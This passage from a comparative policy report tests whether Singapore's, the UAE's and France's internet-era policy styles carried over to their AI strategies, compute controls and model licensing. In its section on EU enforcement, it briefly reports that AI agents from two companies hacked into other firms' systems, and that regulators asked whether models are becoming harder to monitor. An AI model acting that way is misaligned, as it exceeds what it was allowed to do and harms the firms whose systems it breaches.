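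Singapore keeps the gateway label because its censorship left room for business. *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (Kerr, 2014) cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that Singapore restricted political content without giving up the internet's commercial possibilities. The Emirates' label has less support, since it rests on the judgement that free zones for foreign companies are better evidence of the state's main aim than its filters are.

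Hachigian's study of one-party states in East Asia groups China, Vietnam and Singapore together because all three moderately restricted access or content. Hachigian, like Lovelock, sorts countries by degree of control. This report sorts them by aim, so it gives each of the three a different label.

Castro and Atkinson describe several of the policies that raise the other doubts. In 2012 India required computers and other electronics to pass tests in domestic laboratories, using standards that differed from global norms. In 2013 President Dilma Rousseff proposed making foreign internet companies store their data in Brazil. That same year, British internet providers agreed, at the government's request, to filter pornography unless a customer opted out. A 2009 French law let courts suspend the internet access of people who ignored warnings about illegal file sharing. It protected both artists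 and the companies that sold their work, so it fits either of France's labels.

In 2013, Vietnam issued a decree restricting what people could share on social media, possibly including news articles critical of the government. That is political control, so Vietnam's label, like China's, may describe only its second priority.

The evidence on South Korea and Japan is limited. *Adapt and Adopt*, a report by the consultancy BCG, places both in the top ten of a 2012 index of digital economies and credits them with a coherent, long-term approach. Neither finding is a reason to call one country neo-mercantilist and the other internationalist. That distinction has to be based on how each treated its own firms and the rules of the global network.

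Neo-mercantilist is the second-best label for six countries. If many governments now want national AI companies, the second labels could predict better than the first. The main score therefore uses only the first labels, and a separate score uses the second. Counting a success under either label would be too generous, because guessing two of the five styles at random instead of one raises the chance of being right from one in five to two in five.

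### What each style predicts

| Style | Main aim of the AI strategy | Compute controls | Model licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Attract foreign AI firms and data centres | Accept the conditions that suppliers attach to chips | No licence |
| Culturist | Build models in the national language | Give those models priority in public compute | Rules on output; any licence depends on content |
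| Developmentalist | Spread the use of AI and raise growth | Share subsidised compute widely | No licence, and binding rules delayed |
| Neo-mercantilist | Build national champions | Promote domestic chips over foreign ones | Entry rules that favour national firms |
| Internationalist | Develop shared standards and testing | Oppose unilateral trade controls | Shared standards instead of a national licence |

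Most of these predictions follow from the definitions. A gateway state depends on foreign companies, so it has good reason to accept the conditions that chip suppliers or their governments attach to a sale. A neo-mercantilist state would see the same conditions as a reason to make its own chips.

Two predictions are looser than the others. A wish to protect language and morals implies little about chips, so the culturist prediction on compute is mostly a guess about who gets access to public machines. An internationalist state might accept licensing if many countries adopted the same licence, so the internationalist prediction rules out only a licence that one country writes alone.

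Three of the five styles predict no national licence, which is easy to get right. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers even to evaluate their models, which is a lighter burden than a licence. If nine countries in ten have no licence, whatever their internet style, a correct prediction of no licence would favour a theory by at most 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. A correct prediction that a country will put national champions first could favour the theory by as much as 5 to 1, if only one country in five would do so regardless of style. The strategy column also gives each style a different prediction, so it is the most informative of the three.

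### Hits, half-hits and misses

A hit scores one point, a half-hit half a point and a miss nothing. Thirteen countries and three outcomes give 39 scores.

| Style and outcome | Hit | Half-hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway: strategy | The largest commitments go to attracting foreign firms | Foreign and national firms get similar weight | Another aim clearly comes first |
| Gateway: compute | The state accepts suppliers' conditions and adds no barriers | It accepts them but also pays for domestic substitutes | It rejects them or restricts foreign suppliers |
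| Gateway: licensing | No licence or registration duty | A registration duty | A licence |
| Culturist: strategy | National-language or cultural models come first | They are one funded goal among several | No funded programme |
| Culturist: compute | These models get priority in public compute | They get compute through a general scheme | No connection between compute and culture |
| Culturist: licensing | Binding rules limit output to protect language, religion, morals or culture | Such rules are voluntary | No such rules |
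| Developmentalist: strategy | Access and growth come first, whoever the supplier is | They share first place with building national firms | Another aim clearly comes first |
| Developmentalist: compute | Subsidised compute is open to many kinds of user | The scheme is not yet running, or serves a few chosen firms | No scheme |
| Developmentalist: licensing | No licence or general binding AI law, and officials cite growth as the reason to wait | No such law, but for other reasons | A licence or a general binding AI law |
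| Neo-mercantilist: strategy | The largest commitments build national firms | National and foreign firms get similar weight | Another aim clearly comes first |
| Neo-mercantilist: compute | The state funds domestic chips and discourages foreign ones | It funds domestic chips but welcomes foreign ones | It does neither |
| Neo-mercantilist: licensing | A licence or registration duty favours national firms, in law or in practice | The duty treats all firms alike | No licence or registration duty |
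| Internationalist: strategy | Shared standards and testing come first | They are one funded goal among several | They are marginal |
| Internationalist: compute | The state opposes unilateral trade controls and imposes none | It imposes none but takes no position, or joins controls agreed with others | It imposes its own |
| Internationalist: licensing | No national licence, and the state uses shared standards | No licence and no shared standards, or a licence that recognises foreign approvals | A licence on purely national terms |

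Governments often announce more than they do, so the type of evidence matters too. Prabhakar and colleagues use a five-point scale on which a vague acknowledgement of a problem gets two points and a concrete but incomplete provision gets three. In this report, a general statement with no money, legal force or responsible body counts as a half-hit at most, and so does a bill that has not passed.

Prabhakar and colleagues also separate how detailed a document is from how binding it is. They give South Korea's AI Basic Act five points for legal force and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework two, because the Singaporean document, though detailed, is voluntary. By the same reasoning, voluntary guidance never counts as a licence. This rule will sometimes understate a government's real power, since companies may treat a ministry's advice as an order.

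A prediction of absence, such as "no licence", counts as a hit only if a thorough search found nothing, as with the confirmed absences in the survey by Schwab and colleagues. Prabhakar and colleagues mark an item "not scorable" when the evidence supports no conclusion, and this report likewise excludes from the total any cell that nobody could check.

The risk of mistaking missing evidence for absence is greatest for Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Schwab and colleagues cover eight of the thirteen countries, and Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of seven, but neither comparison includes these three.

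### From a match to carry-over

Even a perfect score would show only that a country's AI policy resembles its internet policy. The scoring table is a form of congruence analysis, which checks whether a case matches a theory's predictions. Showing that the internet style carried over to AI also requires causal-process tracing, which looks within a case for evidence of how one thing led to another. Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, treats the two methods as separate designs for small studies. Bennett and Elman, in a survey of qualitative methods, recommend process tracing for studying path dependence.

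*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests of an explanation, which differ in whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting it. Suppose a telecoms ministry licensed websites before 2015 and now registers AI models.

- **Straw in the wind:** this evidence makes an explanation slightly more plausible but is neither necessary nor sufficient. That the same ministry does both jobs is only a straw in the wind, because governments generally rely on existing bodies to govern AI.
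- **Hoop:** an explanation has to pass this test to survive, but passing does not prove it. The ministry must have helped to shape the AI rule before it took effect. If it received the finished rule from somewhere else, its old habits cannot explain the text.
- **Smoking gun:** this evidence strongly supports an explanation, although its absence does not refute it. A drafting note that tells officials to adapt the website licence would qualify.
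- **Doubly decisive:** this evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Single pieces of this kind are rare in social science, but several tests together can sometimes do the same work.

A hit or half-hit counts as carry-over if the link passes the hoop test on timing and at least one smoking-gun test. Reused legal text, a record of successful lobbying, or officials' earlier statements about the lessons of the internet can pass a smoking-gun test. This evidence must concern the aim that matched, because an old rule can be reused for a new aim.

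Collier notes that several straws in the wind can add up to important evidence, so a match with many of them is treated as possible carry-over but left out of the main count. Collier also warns that the same fact can be a smoking gun for one researcher and a straw in the wind for another, depending on what each already knows and assumes, so each claim of carry-over has to include the fact it relies on.

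### The limits of a small comparison

This comparison is what George and Bennett call a "plausibility probe", a preliminary study of a relatively untested theory that helps researchers decide whether a larger test is worthwhile. They add that using this label does not justify lower standards of evidence or easy tests on the most favourable cases.

The thirteen countries were chosen to give every style at least two examples, and all have enough AI policy to study. Ebbinghaus argues in *When less is more* that deliberate selection is normal in small comparisons and that history has already shaped the pool of available countries. Because the sample is not random, the result can support conclusions about these thirteen governments but not about how common carry-over is worldwide.

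With so few countries, luck also matters. If each had a one in five chance of matching its predicted strategy by accident, there would be 2.6 matches on average. Five or more would occur about 10 per cent of the time, and six or more about 3 per cent. Each style covers far fewer countries, so two hits out of two for the gateway style could easily be a coincidence.

Hindsight may be a more serious problem. A single scorer assigned the labels in late 2026, when the larger countries' AI policies were already well known. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* examined ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Project, in which expert coders grade countries' political systems, and found that they disagreed significantly more about periods just before a major democratic crisis. This suggests that knowing the outcome makes earlier years harder to judge, though the years before a crisis may also be ambiguous.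 *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (Weidmann 2023) investigates a related bias, in which easily recalled events influence how coders judge the past.

Using sources written before 2015 gives some protection against hindsight bias, because Castro and Atkinson, Kerr, and Kalathil and Boas could not have adjusted their accounts to fit the AI policies of 2026. But the facts taken from those sources were still chosen with hindsight. A better test would be to give the sources to people who know nothing about current AI policy and ask them to assign the labels.

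A second scorer would also help. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that two evaluators work separately and calculate their agreement before discussing differences. They suggest Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two people agreed on 70 per cent of the cells and chance alone would produce 40 per cent, kappa would be 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. A weighted version counts a hit against a half-hit as a smaller disagreement than a hit against a miss. Kappa can't be calculated with one scorer, so readers have to judge the reasons given for each score. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data*, which reviews five datasets, recommends publishing source lists and written justifications for this purpose.

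Vague categories make it easier for hindsight to bias the scores. "Main aim" is the vaguest term in the scoring table, because almost every AI strategy lists growth, national strength and international cooperation as goals. Money and legal duties therefore count for more than stated goals, and a tie between two aims is a half-hit. A scorer could still describe a subsidy for a national-language model as culturist or neo-mercantilist. The scorer then decides by looking at who could receive the money. If foreign developers could apply, the culturist reading is stronger.

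Countries also influence one another, so their policies may not be independent evidence. This is known as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that societies with similar customs may have copied them from a single source. Braun and Gilardi (2006) urge researchers to treat governments' policy choices as interdependent. Kerr found that internet restrictions clustered by region and among states with similar cultural values, and cites Drezner's claim that Singapore's approach became a model for many East Asian governments, including China's. AI policy has common sources too, because many countries buy chips from the same American suppliers and face the same export rules. If Singapore and the Emirates both accepted those conditions, they might not count as two independent pieces of evidence about the gateway style.

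Copying between countries makes it more likely that many of them will match by accident. If the thirteen countries were fully independent and each had a one in five chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least half matching would be less than 1 per cent. If copying made them behave like only six independent countries, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

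## Did gateway states stay open to foreign AI?

Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the two countries labelled gateway states, have stayed open to foreign AI firms. Before 2015, both tried to attract foreign technology companies while censoring what residents could read online. Both have since accepted American conditions to keep receiving advanced chips. But Singapore's published AI budgets go mostly toward helping people and businesses at home use the technology, and the UAE works with foreign companies through its own national champion.

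### Singapore's internet record

Singapore's government has steered its computer networks since the early 1980s. In *The Internet in Asia through Singapore*, Graham, Kerr and colleagues (2018) trace the state's master plans from IT2000, which they date to 1992, through Connected Island in 2003 to Smart Nation in 2017. One of IT2000's five goals was to turn the country into a global hub. By 2018, fifteen high-capacity undersea cables met in Singapore. It had eight internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, compared with three in Malaysia, and many cloud companies ran their regional business from there. These counts postdate the 2014 cut-off, so they are better evidence of the policy's later results than of its position at the time.

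The same government controlled content. In 1996 the broadcasting regulator created a class licence that automatically covered internet providers and website owners and bound them to a content code. Internet providers also had to block about a hundred sites, most of them pornographic, as a statement of national values. In 2013 the regulator required individual licences for large news sites that reported on Singapore. Each site had to post a S$50,000 bond and remove material within 24 hours if the regulator objected to it.

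In practice, Singapore blocked little online content. *Singapore Is Failing at Digital Sovereignty*, a 2020 opinion essay in Palladium, reports that almost all dissident political sites stayed online and that access to foreign media was unrestricted. Its author argues that Singapore is too open to American culture, and so had a reason to stress the openness. Still, foreign companies could run regional businesses from Singapore with little trouble from the censors, though local news editors had to worry about them.

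### Singapore's AI strategy

The largest sums in Singapore's AI policy go to skills, computing and wider use. Prabhakar and colleagues list S$1 billion for AI over five years, S$270 million to expand the National Supercomputing Centre and related training, and S$150 million for a scheme that helps businesses get computing power. The national strategy sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028 and promotes wider use in finance, healthcare, logistics and public services. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a new tax break for 2027 and 2028 that lets businesses deduct four times their AI spending, up to S$50,000 of spending a year.

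None of Singapore's main AI governance documents is binding. Singapore introduced its Model AI Governance Framework in 2020, and in January 2026 it added a version for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks such as updating a customer database or making a payment. According to the official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026), the framework advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. It also covers technical testing and user training. Organisations may ignore this advice, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

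### Chips that pass through Singapore

Singapore's position as a hub caused trouble once the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, had booked 22 per cent of its sales to customers with operations in Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) replied that only 1 per cent had physically arrived in the country. The rest was billed in Singapore but shipped elsewhere, which is normal where multinational companies do their regional buying. But a company could use the same arrangement to hide a chip's destination.

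Singapore does not enforce the American chip restrictions as such. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, but follows control lists agreed on by many countries. In an *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, the Ministry of Trade and Industry classed the American rules as unilateral, which puts them outside that system.

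Prosecutors have relied on fraud law instead. Lying to a supplier about where servers will end up can be a crime in Singapore even when the shipment breaks only an American rule. In February 2025, police began investigating servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly further. By July 2026 they had seized assets worth S$56 million, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). In November they charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the total at five people and six companies. The courts may not uphold these charges.

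In a statement on Megaspeed, a cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) defended this approach as protecting the country's reputation as a "trusted international trading and business hub". The ministry expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account, and it complained that American authorities had given Singapore's police little help. On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist. The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", the Straits Times reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). If the two governments agree on a mechanism, Singapore will have accepted American checks on its trade without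 adopting the American rules as law.

### Free zones and filters in the UAE

In 2000 Dubai opened Dubai Internet City, a free-zone business park for technology companies. Foreigners could own all of a company there, while elsewhere in the country they usually needed a local majority partner. Microsoft and Oracle were among the early tenants. Outside the zone, the state-controlled telephone company filtered the internet heavily. It blocked pornography, gambling and dating sites, some political and religious sites, and internet calling services that competed with its own. For some years Dubai's free zones had an unfiltered connection, but in 2008 the telecoms regulator extended the national filter to them.

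The UAE government started early on AI, appointing an AI minister in 2017. The first objective in its national strategy was to build a reputation as an AI destination. It has also paid for its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the Falcon models, and G42, a state-backed AI company, helped to build Jais, an Arabic-language model. A country acting only as a trading hub could sell access to other people's models without building its own.

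### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States and named G42 as leader of the consortium. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim, quoted in *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025), estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is G42's project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

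Construction has gone more slowly than the announcements suggested. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promised 500 megawatts in 2026, but *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by December the developer had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. War was one obstacle. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were redesigning the single campus as a network of smaller, fortified sites, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

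Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) includes an estimate that returns on data centres in the UAE would probably fall below American ones if the war caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs and made war insurance necessary. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. The UAE's appeal as a hub also depends on its reliability, which is harder to promise now that it is within range of Iranian missiles.

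### What the UAE accepted in return for chips

American officials worried that China could obtain chips or computing power through the UAE, and G42 reportedly had ties to the Chinese company Huawei. The UAE responded with concessions. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership. The UAE Embassy says the agreement behind it sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. G42 is also testing a system that shows American partners in real time who is using American chips in its clusters. A senior US State Department official described that system as voluntary.

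Even so, the chips came slowly. The first American licences covered data centres that American companies run in the UAE, and none of those chips went to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 alone had wanted 100,000 advanced processors a year. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, subject to security and reporting requirements.

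A July 2026 rule was much more generous. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones not on the list, still need a licence, so Just Security's description of "near-unfettered" access fits the listed companies better than the country. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the United States gives notice otherwise, and the two are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

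The United Arab Emirates' willingness to offer its national champion to foreign owners suggests that it is not set on technological independence. Its ambassador in Washington said, "We are not hedging," but there is some hedging. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, which Just Security interprets as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

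### The scores

These scores are this report's own.

| Outcome | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Miss: skills, computing and wider use at home come first | Half-hit: American firms and G42 share the main project |
| Compute | Hit: it works with American controls and adds no barriers | Hit: it accepted monitoring, reporting and ownership conditions |
| Licensing | Hit: no licence or registration duty | Hit: no licence or registration duty |
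| Total | 2 out of 3 | 2.5 out of 3 |

Singapore counts as a miss because the scoring rule is based on spending, and the country's AI budget goes to the aims of a developmentalist state. This is the most debatable score. Singapore plainly welcomes foreign AI companies, and a more lenient scorer could give half a point because commercial cloud providers supply much of the computing. A hub may also attract companies with low taxes and dependable courts, which don't appear in an AI budget.

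The two gateway states therefore scored 4.5 points out of 6, but only half a point out of 2 on strategy, the outcome that best separates the styles. The correct predictions on licensing are weak evidence, because most of the countries that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, including these two, have no licensing requirement. The two correct predictions on compute provide little more evidence than one would, because both governments were dealing with the same American officials.

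### What connects the two periods

In Singapore, one agency connects internet regulation to AI governance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the 2026 framework for AI agents, was formed in 2016 by merging a body that had promoted computer networks with one that had licensed websites. The agency shaped the AI frameworks from the start, so the connection passes the hoop test. However, its methods changed. The 1996 class licence automatically covered everyone who ran a website in Singapore and legally bound them to a code, whereas AI developers have no such licence and the AI frameworks are not legally binding.

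Carry-over from internet policy would be clear if officials had said, before the first framework, that they chose voluntary rules for AI because a light touch had worked for the internet. Without such a statement, the two correct predictions about Singapore are only possible cases of carry-over.

The chip cases also involve an old law, but that 2002 act regulates trade, and the charges are for ordinary fraud. Singapore was a port and trading centre long before it had an internet policy. That history could explain both its undersea cables and its care over chips, in which case its earlier internet policy did not cause its AI policy.

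The UAE's early internet policy and its AI campus in Abu Dhabi share a business model, but no institution from the internet years is known to have shaped the campus deal, so this link fails the hoop test. Dubai Internet City, a free zone, gave foreign companies special terms and a site from which they could serve the region. The Abu Dhabi campus works in much the same way. Hit 96.7, a local radio station, reported that the campus would supply computing to the wider region, and G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a future export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. But Dubai's government built the free zone, while the campus belongs to Abu Dhabi, a different emirate with far more oil money, and G42 was founded only in 2018. Cheap energy and a large investment fund may be enough to explain the campus.

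### Open trade and controlled speech

The term "gateway" describes how these states treated companies more than how they treated readers. Even companies faced limits in the UAE, where blocks on internet calls protected a telephone company's income. In 2008, the UAE regulator had to choose between an unfiltered connection for foreign firms in the free zones and a uniform national filter. It chose the filter, and the firms stayed.

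In AI policy, Singapore and the UAE again regulate speech more strictly than commerce. Singapore's guidance for companies on AI agents is voluntary, but a 2024 law bans publishing realistic footage of election candidates during a campaign if it was made with AI or otherwise manipulated. An earlier law lets officials order anyone who posts a false statement to attach a correction, whether or not AI produced the statement. The UAE's Media Council warned in 2025 that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval breaks its content rules, but the country places no comparable duty on companies that train models there. These content rules apply to whoever publishes the material, so a foreign AI developer can comply with them at little cost.

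Culturist is the second-best label for both countries, and it fits some of the evidence, which supports the doubt about the labels. Each government has funded models in local or regional languages as one goal among several, so the culturist strategy prediction earns half a point per country. The Emirati rule on national symbols would earn a full point, while Singapore's election law would earn none because it protects voting more than culture. The culturist label therefore earns 2 points out of 4, excluding the compute outcome for lack of evidence, compared with 4.5 out of 6 for the gateway label. The gateway label does better, but mainly on predictions that were easy to get right. Someone forecasting these two governments would do best to use the gateway label for their dealings with companies and the culturist label for what they let the public see.

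### What being a hub has meant for AI safety

Alignment-relevant policy concerns whether advanced models are tested and kept under human control, and whether their failures are reported. Singapore has done the most on testing. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies can use to check a system against published principles. A newer starter kit covers applications built on language models, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information says guidelines for testing AI agents are being prepared. Singapore has had an AI safety institute since 2024 and leads the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

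In April 2025 Singapore also hosted researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who then published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Its premise is that rival countries and companies can share some safety research because nobody gains from an accident. Singapore was a natural host because it is small and on good terms with both the United States and China, and its role as host may be the clearest benefit that a gateway style has brought to AI safety.

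The same style limits what Singapore can demand. A hub that wants foreign developers to stay has little reason to impose a duty they could avoid by leaving, and Singapore hosts no developer of frontier models. Its institute can test a model and publish the result but cannot stop a release. Singapore's advice on human checkpoints for agents is detailed but voluntary.

The conditions attached to chips in the UAE have focused on who uses the computers. Tracking a cluster's users can show that a banned Chinese company has gained access, but it does not show whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing a plan for severe risks, but the government has not made those commitments law.

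The campus matters because it could hold some of the most capable models in the world. According to Just Security, the July 2026 rule removed the limits that earlier export licences had placed on remote access by Chinese users, and left American officials less able to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. If G42 becomes an American company, Washington will recover some of that oversight, and Abu Dhabi will have even less say over the models in its territory.

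## Did culturist states regulate AI to protect national values?

Of the three countries labelled culturist, only Vietnam has written national culture into a binding AI law. France has worked harder to protect its leading AI company than the French language, and most of the binding rules on its AI models come from the EU. Saudi Arabia has paid for Arabic models, but it also wants to rent computing power to the rest of the world.

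### France before 2015

France had a popular online service, Minitel, before most people had heard of the internet. Users reached it through a small screen and keyboard connected to a telephone line. Dauncey (1997), in *A Cultural Battle*, traces its growth from a 1980 trial with 55 residents of Saint-Malo to six and a half million terminals in 1994. By then it offered about 25,000 services, including train timetables, banking and mail order. France Telecom, the state telephone company, had invested so much in Minitel that it did not decide to offer internet access until 1996.

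Dauncey describes two French fears about the internet, that English-language websites might weaken French culture and that American companies might overrun a protected industry. The first fear is culturist and the second neo-mercantilist. Minitel is better evidence of the second, since the state built the technology and tried to export it. The state did not use Minitel to protect morals either. Schulte (2009) reports in *Self-Colonizing eEurope* that dating and erotic services made up 8 per cent of Minitel activity, and that the government taxed them at 33 per cent.

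The culturist label has better support in trade and language policy. In the world trade talks that ended in 1993, France persuaded its European partners not to promise to open their film and television markets. France argued that a film carries a country's language and stories and so is not an ordinary product, a position known as the "cultural exception". It won a similar exclusion in 2013, before the EU began trade talks with the United States. A 1994 law required French in advertising and many other public uses. Two language associations used it to sue the Metz campus of an American university over its English-only website, but a court dismissed the case on procedural grounds.

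In 2000 two French groups, one of Jewish students and one opposed to racism, sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. Three experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90 per cent if it also asked visitors their nationality. The judge ordered Yahoo to block French visitors from the auctions within three months or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo contested the order in American courts but banned most such items from its auctions in January 2001. The ruling is the clearest culturist case in the French record because no French competitor stood to gain from it.

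The 2009 anti-piracy law is more ambiguous, because it protected record companies and film studios as well as artists. Its first version let a new agency disconnect people who kept sharing files illegally, but France's Constitutional Council ruled that only a court could do that. A second version gave that power to judges, and in 2013 the government abolished the penalty.

### Mistral and the French language

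Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, builds the best-known European AI models. France's state investment bank has bought shares in it, and the armed forces ministry has agreed to use its products. Mistral's models work in many languages, so supporting the company is not the same as supporting the French language.

France also pays for French-language AI, on a smaller scale. A publicly funded consortium used Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, to train a model called Lucie on roughly equal amounts of French and English text. The consortium took Lucie's chatbot offline within days of its launch in January 2025, after users mocked its answers, including one that described eggs laid by cows. France also hosts a European consortium for language data at Villers-Cotterêts, where the king issued a decree in 1539 that made French the language of the courts.

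At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Most of the money was private and much of it was foreign, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Two earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea, had concentrated on severe risks from advanced models. In Paris, investment and the spread of AI took up much more of the programme.

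### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as exam scoring or credit checks. It also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, whatever people later do with them.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk" (harm on a large scale), have further duties. The risks they must address include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

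The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of word fragments it learned from. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same training data would exceed it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

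The threshold is a rough measure, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing power. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold on its own but had not committed to doing so.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign and, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, objected that the code went far beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still find another way to comply with the law.

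Under these rules, a provider must notify the Commission about its most advanced models and manage their risks, but it doesn't need a license or other approval before releasing them. The Commission can act after release.

### Enforcement and delay

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, require safety measures, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. The office prefers to begin with technical talks. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

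The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies hacked into other firms' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

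Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

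### French aims under European law

The EU's AI Act applies in France without a French law to adopt it. The French parliament can't replace the Act's rules for general-purpose models with a licence based on French culture. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those rules. France still controls its spending, public purchasing and defence, and much of its law on speech.

European rules had overridden national ones before. Schulte argues that European governments first treated the internet as a public utility for national companies to run, then switched to competition and private enterprise around 2000. But Venturelli found that national traditions also changed the EU's plans for the information society. A French style could therefore survive in the positions France takes in Brussels.

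France and Germany have mostly favoured lighter rules. In November 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, they joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct for the most general models instead of binding duties. The final law kept the binding duties. In 2025 France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the computing threshold at which a model counts as "systemic". Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that they wanted to ease the burden on local firms. In November 2025 the two governments called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

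The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations matters to Mistral. Schwab and colleagues place the company's models below 10²⁶, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ to train, enough for the presumption to apply. A higher threshold would help a French company without benefiting French culture, so supporting one is a neo-mercantilist position.

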